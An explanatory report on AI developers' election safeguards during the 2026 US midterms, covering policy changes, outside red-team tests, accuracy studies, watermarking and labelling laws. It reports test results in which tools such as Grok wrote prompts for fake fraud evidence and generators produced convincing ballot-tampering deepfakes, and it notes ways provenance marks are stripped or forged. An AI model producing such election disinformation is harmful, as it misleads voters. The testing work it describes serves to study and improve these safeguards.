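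The defence of voter targeting is that campaigns have legally sorted voters and tailored their leaflets for decades, and that the harm comes from lying to voters, not from choosing which true things to tell them. This position is reasonable, but it differs from Anthropic's position a year earlier, when the company treated targeting as a harm in itself. Anthropic says it has refined its political rules in every version, but by the test used here this change is a limited erosion. The "backsliding" letter that senior Democrats sent on 20 October concerned false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content, and Anthropic still prohibits customers from producing any of these.

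Anthropic ruled out targeted campaigns for 29 months from June 2024, first as part of the blanket ban and then by name. OpenAI still rules them out. The two companies started the 2024 campaign with much the same rule but now differ on personalised persuasion, the use that originally worried OpenAI. This difference would be surprising if AI developers simply copied each other, as platforms sometimes seemed to.

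Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its help for voters. Its 2024 pop-up, which sent people to TurboVote, returned as a banner in April 2026. In October the company added Democracy Works' data and live results to Claude itself, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Gemini's restriction on election questions dated from December 2023 and was still in force in August 2024. In June 2026 Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, were answering election questions, so the restriction on Gemini lasted between 8 and 30 months. Ordinary search still left out AI summaries on such topics in June, but by September Google had announced that the summaries would include voting information.

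A chatbot that refuses all election questions gives no wrong answers, but it gives no useful ones either. Google refined its rule for people who want to know where to vote, since a reply that draws on official data serves them better than a refusal. Refusal still has an advantage for questions about candidates. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. A chatbot that still declined to discuss elections would not have repeated them.

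Political pressure may have pushed Google towards answering. Bernard noted that the right accuses AI companies of having biased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss a political topic against a model when they measure bias. Google's elections page does not discuss bias, so its motive here is an inference.

Google's page describes its rules for search, advertising and YouTube, but does not explain how the company stops people from making deceptive election media with Gemini or with its image and video generators, Nano Banana and Veo. Google has at least given politicians access to YouTube's likeness detection, which looks for AI imitations of a person.

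Microsoft's 2023 election plan covered C2PA labels, threat monitoring, help for election offices and partnerships to bring reliable election sources into Bing. It barely addressed Microsoft's own generative AI, so even a full renewal would have left Copilot mostly uncovered. Bernard found no new version by June 2026. That alone is weak evidence that Microsoft was retreating from its promises, but in 2025 the company had also given up about half its commitments under the EU's disinformation code, including one on deepfakes in Bing, which makes an oversight less likely.

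In November 2023 Meta barred political advertisers from its new generative AI tools for making ads because it wanted to understand the tools' risks better before letting advertisers use them on sensitive subjects. It is unclear whether the bar still stood in 2026. Meta's election statement for the midterms covers labels on AI-made ads and posts, action against influence campaigns and extra account security for public figures. Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for the Meta AI assistant or the Llama models.

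Llama's terms prohibit creating disinformation, but Meta has published Llama models for anyone to download, and it cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computer. Meta would therefore be almost unable to enforce the ban even if it never changed the terms.

### xAI, Perplexity and ElevenLabs

xAI has no clear election policy. Its chatbot, Grok, told users of X in the summer of 2024 that Kamala Harris could not replace Joe Biden at the top of the Democratic ticket, which was false, as Clapman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information*, reported. Two years later it would happily endorse candidates, according to press reports that Bernard cited. X does forbid its users to post false voting information, so the same company polices what people write there but has published no matching rule for what its own model writes. A developer that promises nothing also has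 nothing to withdraw, so a count of broken pledges would make xAI look better than it should.

Perplexity prohibits using its search engine for political campaigning. It opened its election hub in the month of the 2024 vote, so the hub's inactivity in June 2026 does not prove that the company had permanently abandoned it.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, came under early scrutiny after press reports that its software had generated the fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters. It suspended the account involved, answered all three requests for a progress report under the Munich accord, and still had specific election rules and some technical safeguards in June 2026. Nothing suggests that it has loosened them. Written rules don't show how well safeguards work, however. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators in October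 and found real safety improvements at only one company.

### Election war rooms

On 28 October 2026, in the last week of the midterm campaign, OpenAI copied the social media platforms by announcing an Election Operations Center, which the press called a war room. It was meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models against the company's terms and to stop the models themselves from going rogue, according to Parks (2026), *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*.

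Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said the centre was "bringing our teams together to respond quickly to emerging issues". He pointed to the voting-information partnerships and the cartoon rule for pictures of election trouble, such as long queues at polling stations. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the centre was to stay active until officials had counted all the votes.

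On the day of the 2026 midterm elections, the Chinese journalist 陈 (2026) reported for the news site The Paper, in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each set up an election war room for the first time. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called this an old playbook and asked whether it was working.

AI developers could cut their election teams, as Meta reportedly did after the 2022 midterms and X did in 2023. Voters can learn little about a company's plans for the next election from a temporary team set up days before a vote. But OpenAI assembled its centre from existing staff, so closing it need not mean losing anyone. Cuts to permanent teams, such as OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team and Anthropic's threat intelligence team, would matter more. OpenAI has published reports on the misuse it finds since February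 2024 and has promised to continue, so outsiders will notice if the reports become less frequent or stop in 2027.

### What was still in place after 3 November

OpenAI and Anthropic both still banned election interference in the usage policies that took effect after the election. OpenAI's policy took effect 17 days after the vote and kept the ban on campaigning. Anthropic's took effect nine days after the vote and omitted the ban on targeting.

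Anthropic also reported on how the election had gone, as it had after the 2024 vote. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 3 December, says that on election day about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information. Requests for help comparing the choices or picking one were far more common for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters tend to know less.

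Anthropic said that misuse had remained rare. In October, its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) had put misuse at about 0.002% of conversations, or about five in a one-week sample of 250,000. With a count so small, another week could easily have produced two or twelve. The figure comes from the consumer app, so it does not cover businesses that build on Claude through its developer interface. It also depends on Anthropic's policy at the time. A request to write an ordinary campaign leaflet broke that policy in 2024 but no longer counted as misuse by 2026.

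There is no comparable evidence from after the vote for Google, Microsoft, Meta or the smaller companies. Some services, such as the live vote counts, were always going to end with the election season.

OpenAI's refusal of political ads is the promise most at risk of lapsing, because the election cycle it named in May is over and the company has an advertising business to build. OpenAI justified the refusal as consistent with its rule against scaled campaign messaging, but that rule governs what customers make with its tools. It would not stop a campaign from buying space in ChatGPT for an ad made elsewhere.

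## What outside tests of AI election safeguards found

Outsiders can compare a developer's written rules from one year to the next, but they have to test the product to learn whether a safeguard still works. Several groups tested chatbots and image generators before the 2026 midterms, and a few did so more than once.

### Why testers repeat the same requests

A single test measures the failure rate on one day. If testers put the same requests to the same product months later, any difference must come from the product or from chance. Repeating the test is the most direct way for outsiders to measure how long a safeguard lasts, since it works even when a company changes the safeguard without announcing it.

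The most thorough repeated test is *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025). The researchers turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 descriptions of photographs. Every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024, they sent all 400 to image generators from OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, for a total of 7,200 requests to each company.

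Stability AI blocked almost none of the test prompts until late October. Two weeks before the election, its blocking rate jumped to about 64%, and to 96% for prompts about people on the presidential tickets. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the vote. The researchers saw no clear change in the company's policy that would explain this. Many of the prompts described harmless scenes such as rallies, so a low blocking rate was not a fault in itself. But someone who tested Stability AI only on election day would have wrongly concluded that the higher rate was permanent.

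OpenAI was steadier, blocking between 15% and 20% of prompts in most weeks and rewriting the rest, so that only 1% still named a politician. StarryAI did not block any prompts.

Image generators respond partly at random, so a repeated test can give a different result even if the maker has changed nothing. When OpenAI blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked a nearly identical wording only 25% of the time, not much above its overall rate of 17%. A generator that refuses a certain request half the time will refuse in April and comply in October in one case out of four (0.5 × 0.5). Ten tries on each date would remove most of the doubt, because such a generator would refuse all ten only about once in a thousand times. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* made the same point in 2024, adding that many companies offer no interface for automated testing, which makes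 large samples expensive.

### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center had already scored the Munich accord's signatories on their own reports, and between February and August 2026 it tested their products. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes these tests and the repeat in October.

The researchers tested text first. They used the profiles and posts of election deniers to present six popular chatbots with false claims about topics such as rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by non-citizens. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

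The replies surprised Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study and had expected the chatbots to flatter users by agreeing with them. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the replies often praised the user's patriotism while presenting contrary facts, an approach that research suggests is more persuasive.

The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that a bribed election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, which the AI companies could not have prevented.

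The researchers then asked the chatbots to write 100 prompts for generating false evidence of election fraud. Most refused. Grok wrote them, replying that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. In a later run it wrote the prompts without giving that reason. xAI has no clear election policy, so Grok was not breaking any published rule.

Every tool that the researchers asked for images, video or audio produced some convincing false material. Examples included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added official seals or real officials that nobody had asked for. Others removed one incriminating detail instead of refusing. For example, Runway, a video and image company, made a scene of ballot tampering but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots.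 Most chatbots also failed to recognise the fakes as AI-made.

In October the centre put its image prompts to six generators again.

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Made cartoons or refused | Better |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text | Worse |
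| Gemini | Made convincing fakes | Made more realistic ones | Worse |
| Three others | Made convincing fakes | Little different | None |

The details for Gemini and the three unnamed generators come from EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Gemini's new images also lacked the visible watermark that its images had in the spring.

ChatGPT's result is the best outside evidence in 2026 that a developer kept an election promise. The testers found that ChatGPT followed the cartoon rule OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had also fixed an inconsistency from the spring, when the faster version of ChatGPT applied weaker limits than the slower one to a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

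The evidence against Meta AI is weaker. It is mainly one request that Meta AI refused in April and granted in October, which could happen by chance. Still, Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its AI assistant, so Meta had no public commitment that would have led anyone there to keep the refusal in place.

Ahmed and Doyle claimed in their headline for the October results that major models were "more willing than ever" to create fake election images. That fits two of the six generators, but three barely changed and the most widely used chatbot improved.

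The two rounds were about six months apart, and both came before the vote. Platforms mostly withdrew their rules in the ten months after an election, so running the same prompts again in the spring or summer of 2027 would be more informative.

### How the results compare with 2024

In *Fake Image Factories* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on the early 2024 versions of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and obtained election disinformation in 41% of cases. Half the runs concerned candidates and half concerned voting. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%. An image counted only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*.

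This study used different prompts, tools and pass marks from the Brennan Center's, so the two can't show whether image generators as a group became safer. They do suggest that the tools' weaknesses have changed. In 2024 all four tools were especially prone to making false scenes of voting, while only some made false pictures of candidates. ChatGPT now handles scenes of voting well but seems to have become worse with candidates.

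Days after the Brennan Center published its October results, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In an earlier test of 20 false news stories, NewsGuard had obtained such images twice from OpenAI's DALL-E, nine times from Midjourney and 16 times from Grok. The prompts differed, so the rise from 10% to 80% is not a strict measure of change.

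But the newer result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's January 2024 promise, recounted by AlgorithmWatch, that DALL-E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Later that year, Greene and colleagues found that OpenAI was removing politicians' names from nearly every prompt. By October 2026, OpenAI had apparently either dropped this safeguard for its new generator or kept one that usually failed. The cartoon rule covers election interference, so OpenAI could fully comply with it while its tool made false pictures of a candidate.

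### Answers to voters' questions

Tests of voting information cover the promise that developers have expanded most since 2024. Early that year, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found that about half of the answers it collected from AI models were inaccurate in the judgment of most of its testers. Meta's Llama 2 produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message.

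Three groups ran larger tests before the midterms.

| Test | Date | Answers | Wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | 497 | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | 402 | 0% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, English | June 2026 | 900 | 12% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Spanish | June 2026 | 900 | 18% |
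| Innovating for the Public Good | Oct 2026 | Sample from 151,872 | 13.9% |

The groups asked different questions about different places, so these figures do not show that chatbots improved and then got worse. Of the three, only States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) had two rounds, and the second covered only three of the six states in the first.

During the second round, around 2 February 2026, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries on election questions with bare lists of links. A list of links makes no claims, so it can't contain a factual error, and this helped Google reach a 0% error rate. The written summaries had mentioned a state's official election website 55.6% of the time, but the lists never did. ChatGPT's improvement was more meaningful because it still wrote full answers, but only 39.4% of them mentioned an official site. It also left out at least one declared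 candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran a harder test, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). ISD chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were under dispute. For each state, it asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about false or disputed claims, in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. The table gives the share of ordinary questions that each model answered accurately and completely.

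| Model | Developer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | 38% |

Each English figure rests on 150 answers, so it has a margin of error of up to eight points. The top two models' lead is real, but the order of the other four means little. Most of the faults were omissions, such as a missing deadline, but the factual errors could be serious. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline for correcting a signature that officials could not match. They said five business days after the election, but the rule for 2026 was five calendar days.

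On the leading questions, the models rejected the false or misleading claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed it in 11 of 600 responses. This agrees with the Brennan Center's result. ISD's researchers think the models do well because journalists and fact-checkers have already refuted the best-known claims. The models gave weaker answers on claims that are harder to refute, such as those about ballot collection.

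NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false foreign stories only about three-quarters of the time. One possible explanation is that chatbots depend on the fact-checkers whom Meta stopped paying in the US. If so, their answers could get worse without any change in a developer's rules.

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven products closer to the vote. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 5.9% of the answers given in October on voting logistics could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Spanish-speaking users got a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of their voting questions,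 compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR reported the findings on the eve of the election (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of its consumer app. The nonprofit answered that it had obtained similar results through the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI disputed some of the findings, Meta gave a general statement, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond.

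Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because developers often add election safeguards to the app and not to the underlying model. ISD also queried five of its six models through developer interfaces and warned that voters might see something different. It added that its June data might not reflect Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with Democracy Works. But businesses build products on the developer interface, and voters who use those products may not get the safeguards. Anthropic could settle the dispute by publishing its consumer app's error rate on the same questions. Instead, it wrote in December that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources, which can be true even when the answer given with the link is wrong.

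A chatbot's answers can also be misleading because of its sources, even when its other safeguards work. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that NPR found ChatGPT cited websites posing as local news outlets in about half of its answers about competitive House races, 19 in all. One of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about one Democratic candidate. Refusing harmful requests does not prevent this, because the voter has asked an ordinary question.

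### Misuse that developers say they stopped

Developers publish their own evidence that their safeguards work, mostly as accounts of operations they have shut down. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough that "legitimate outlets" were publishing them, according to Ahmed.

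The report is good evidence that governments use ChatGPT for deception and that OpenAI looks for such operations, but it is poor evidence of what share OpenAI catches. That share is called recall, the measure used in the audit of Facebook's political ads, and it depends on how many violations a company missed. A developer that stops ten operations in a year has a recall of 91% if it misses one and 9% if it misses 100, but its public report would be the same in both cases.

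Researchers could estimate how much Facebook missed because the ads were public. Chatbot conversations are private, for good reasons, so only the developer can search them, and it can't count what its search missed. Shortly before the 2024 election, the Atlantic Council (2024) judged that Russia, Iran or China almost certainly had AI-assisted operations that nobody had yet discovered.

Changes in the number of reports are also ambiguous. An increase could mean more abuse or better detection, while a decrease could mean that manipulators had given up or that the company had cut the team looking for them, as social media platforms did. OpenAI's count of more than 250,000 rejected requests for images of the 2024 candidates is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many requests succeeded and how many of the rejected ones were harmless.

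### Have fakes changed an election?

One objection to this testing is that nobody has shown that AI fakes have changed the result of a major election. If fakes don't change results, a developer that weakens its safeguards does little damage, and how long its pledges last hardly matters.

The Brennan Center, which had warned about AI, conceded in *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* that the worst predictions for the 2024 US election had not come true. The Atlantic Council observed that people treated most deepfakes more like memes than like evidence. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* found that many misleading videos were real footage edited without AI, and that prominent people didn't need fakes to spread false claims. Donald Trump repeatedly claimed in speeches and interviews that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and by October 2024 more than half of Americans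 were concerned about non-citizens voting.

Evidence from 2026 is incomplete. By 26 October, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, but its count doesn't show how many involved AI. EconoTimes pointed out that neither this count nor the Brennan Center's tests measure how many voters saw a fake or whether it affected their choices. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the vote still considered basic questions about AI's reliability and effectiveness in elections open.

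Safeguards also can't stop a well-funded operation from running a freely available model on its own computers and removing its restrictions. Greene and colleagues answer that ordinary users, who mostly lack the skill to do this, spread most misleading political content, so the popular commercial tools matter more. This argument is plausible for casual fakes, but much less so for foreign intelligence services.

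The objection is a good reason to doubt dramatic claims about deepfakes, but a weaker reason to drop safeguards. The Center for Democracy & Technology concluded from its interviews with campaign professionals that the safeguards may be part of the reason so little happened in 2024. Nobody knows how much worse the election would have been without them. Misinformation can also do harm without changing the result. Norden said it had led to threats of violence against election officials.

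Wrong answers about voting can do harm more directly, since they don't need to persuade anyone. An Arizona voter who believed the outdated signature deadline could lose their vote. No one has counted such voters either, but the number of people exposed is growing. Anthropic reported that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another review, which covered 3,000 AI-written voter guides and found basic errors at rates of up to 48%.

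This kind of safeguard can also fail without anyone deciding to withdraw it. Pennsylvania, Arizona and Minnesota all changed voting rules between 2024 and 2026, and the models ISD tested still gave the old ones. Developers have to keep updating their information, and ISD noted that companies usually arrange outside help before major national elections, which leaves primaries and off-year local elections less well covered.

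## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated media

Marking AI-generated media is the election promise that outsiders can check most easily. A tester makes a picture with an AI tool, looks for a mark in the file, posts the picture on a social network and checks whether a label appears. Anyone can notice a missing label, but only someone who knew Arizona's rules would notice that a chatbot had given voters an outdated deadline. A tester can also learn a lot from a few tries, because a company's software usually marks all files of one type or none of them, while refusals vary with the wording of a request and partly by chance.

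A voter sees a label only if the developer marks the picture and the platform then finds the mark and labels the picture. Google and Meta develop AI and run platforms, so they have promised both to mark pictures and to label them.

### One picture, from prompt to feed

Suppose somebody uses ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a candidate at a rally that never took place, then posts it on Instagram.

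OpenAI's software attaches C2PA metadata, which users may know as Content Credentials. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) explains the method. The software calculates hashes, short codes derived from the picture and the information about it, and signs them with a cryptographic key that identifies the signer. If anyone alters the picture afterwards, the codes no longer match. One field in the metadata records whether the content came from a camera, an AI model or a mixture. An editing program that supports the standard, such as Photoshop, adds its own signed record with a hash of the earlier one, so the records form a chain.

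The software also embeds a SynthID watermark in the picture itself. According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), people can't see the signal, but a matching detector can recover it after someone has cropped, compressed, filtered or screenshotted the file. The watermark carries less information than the metadata. It can show that a picture came from OpenAI, but not how it was edited.

A visible mark, such as a logo in the corner, would be the simplest signal for voters. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT adds one if the user asks for it, but someone who wants to deceive voters won't ask for one.

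The signals become less reliable once the picture leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove the metadata, and gives this as its reason for adding the SynthID watermark. Heavy compression, cropping or noise can degrade that too.

Instagram then has to check for the right metadata. In March 2026 it seemed to read a tag defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, but not C2PA metadata, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Meta's own image tool used the IPTC tag. OpenAI put the same information inside the C2PA record, so Instagram would probably have missed the picture of the rally even if its metadata had survived the upload.

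Some platforms find a signal but don't show a label. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it.

People who set out to deceive can also photograph a fake on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures, which gives the false scene genuine credentials. Skilled attackers can forge the records. Anyone can choose a tool that adds no marks, and Katz reported in August 2026 that Midjourney still attached no C2PA record. Labels therefore work best against casual users, who don't bother to remove the marks.

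### Which companies adopted which signals

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images from DALL-E 3 in 2024, and later to output from its newer image generator and its video generator, Sora. It also joined the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* still listed OpenAI as using only metadata for images, while Google used its SynthID watermark.

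On 19 May 2026 OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images made with ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool) or its developer interface. It also previewed a public checker that looks for both the watermark and metadata recording a file's origin. The checker now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. The checker recognises only content processed by OpenAI's tools. If it finds no signal, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its marks or come from another company.

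OpenAI's promise to mark its images has lasted since 2024 and now covers more than it did at the start. It is among the most durable election-related promises by AI developers, although OpenAI made it for reasons that go well beyond elections.

Google created the SynthID watermark and extended it to text in May 2024. CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* cited this at the time as progress on the Munich accord, but also reported experts' warnings that watermarks were immature and easy to bypass. By March 2026, Google was also applying C2PA metadata more consistently. It opened its SynthID Detector to the public worldwide on 7 October, four weeks before the midterms, according to Voss's *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (2026). The detector recognises watermarks from Google and from partners that use SynthID.

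Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee too, but in March 2026 Indicator found that Meta's AI tool did not seem to add C2PA metadata. That may have changed, as HaystackID's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* cites a Tech Times report of 2 August that lists Meta among the companies using C2PA or SynthID.

Some camera makers have also adopted C2PA, which lets photographers show that a picture is real. Leica was first, followed by Sony, Canon and Google, with its Pixel 10 phone. Katz, who leads policy at a provenance company and so has an interest in the standard's success, calls Apple's absence the most important gap.

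### How often platforms labelled AI posts

The platforms made their labelling promises in 2024. Nick Clegg of Meta stressed in February that people should know when realistic content came from AI, and LinkedIn and Google made similar statements in May and September. Indicator tested these promises in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said labelling would improve.

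Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the labelling rates, and IPTC explains which companies' content each platform recognised.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Content recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta AI |
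| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta AI, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta AI |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta AI |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta AI |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the IPTC tag that Meta used. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google had adopted. If Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally, a platform that missed one company's content entirely would score 67%. Most of the failures at these two platforms were therefore due to incompatible formats, not to marks lost at random. Such failures are fairly easy to fix. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said the platforms had the talent to do it "tomorrow" but lacked the will.

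Every platform except Instagram improved between the audits. Instagram still labelled only one in seven AI images, 25 months after Clegg's statement. Bernard reported in June that Meta's plan for the 2026 midterms included identifying AI-generated posts through C2PA. Either Meta had changed Instagram since March, or it was promising more than Instagram's users were getting.

These results are much lower than the 84% average on provenance for makers of images and audio in the study of the White House commitments. That study counted marking systems, while Indicator counted labels that reached the viewer.

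Labelling only some AI pictures can also make unlabelled pictures look more trustworthy than they are. If half of the realistic pictures of an event were AI-made and the platform never labelled a real photograph by mistake, 25% of unlabelled pictures would be AI-made at LinkedIn's labelling rate (0.33 / 1.33). At Instagram's rate the share would be 46% (0.86 / 1.86), so users would learn almost nothing from a missing label. The true shares may be higher, since Indicator's March audit left out tools such as Midjourney. Maurice Jakesch, who studies the social effects of computing at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that patchy labels could affect online trust in unexpected ways.

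Both audits came before OpenAI added SynthID to its images. They also preceded YouTube's move on 27 May 2026, reported by the marketing firm Passionfruit, to automatically label realistic AI content that creators had not disclosed. Labelling rates may therefore have been higher by the midterms than in March.

### Chatbots as judges of pictures

A voter who sees no label may ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center tried this in 2026 with the fake election media it had generated. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad". They often described their own generated images as real, linked them to events or credited them to real photographers.

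The center tested the chatbots again after California's law on marking AI media took effect on 2 August. Norden said Gemini was the only one that looked at the metadata, and it did better as a result. It also became more cautious, reporting what it found in the file and advising users to consult other sources when that was inconclusive. In October the center concluded that most chatbots "aren't looking for" the labels (Ahmed 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

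The remedy is for chatbots to read the marks instead of judging pictures by appearance. OpenAI has offered other developers access to its checker since July, so connecting such a tool to a chatbot should not be difficult. It would help only with pictures whose marks had survived and were in a format the chatbot could read. Chatbots would still make mistakes about the rest. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content even after it had published articles on the subject.

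Google removed the visible watermark from Gemini's images within months of a national election, while Gemini was becoming better at detecting AI images. Google's reason is unclear. A visible mark is easy to crop out, and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is more durable. But people can see a visible mark without uploading the picture to a detector, which few will do while scrolling through a feed. The visible mark was also the one signal that worked without a platform's help.

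### California's act and the EU's Article 50

For three years AI developers marked their output because they had chosen to. Two laws changed that on 2 August 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act began as SB 942, passed in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms. As the act stood in August, it applied to developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users that were publicly accessible in the state. They had to do three things for images, video and audio, though not for text:

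- embed a hidden disclosure that gives, where feasible, the developer's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier;
- offer a free tool with which people can check whether content came from the developer's own system;
- give users the option of adding a visible label.

Only public officials can sue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. If a court counted a missing checker as one violation per day, the penalty for a full year would be about $1.8 million, which is little for the largest developers.

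On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The March version of the bill also dropped the duty to offer visible labels, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026). Even before SB 1000, the act only required companies to give users the option of a visible label, so Google could stop adding a visible mark to Gemini's images by default without breaking the law.

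Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader in that it covers text. Developers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter requirements for evident satire and fiction. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

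| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Aug 2026 | California | Developers add hidden marks and offer a free checker |
| 2 Aug 2026 | EU | New systems mark their output; users of AI disclose deepfakes |
| 2 Dec 2026 | EU | Older systems mark their output |
| 1 Jan 2027 | California | Large platforms find marks, show them to users and stop knowingly removing them |
| 1 Jan 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders build in marks for real content |

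Neither law requires C2PA or SynthID by name. Norden pointed out that California also doesn't require one company's tool to read another's marks. A voter with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try several checkers. Google's public detector reduces this problem for the companies that share SynthID. HaystackID noted that California also doesn't prohibit distributing software that removes marks. A bill with such a ban failed in 2024.

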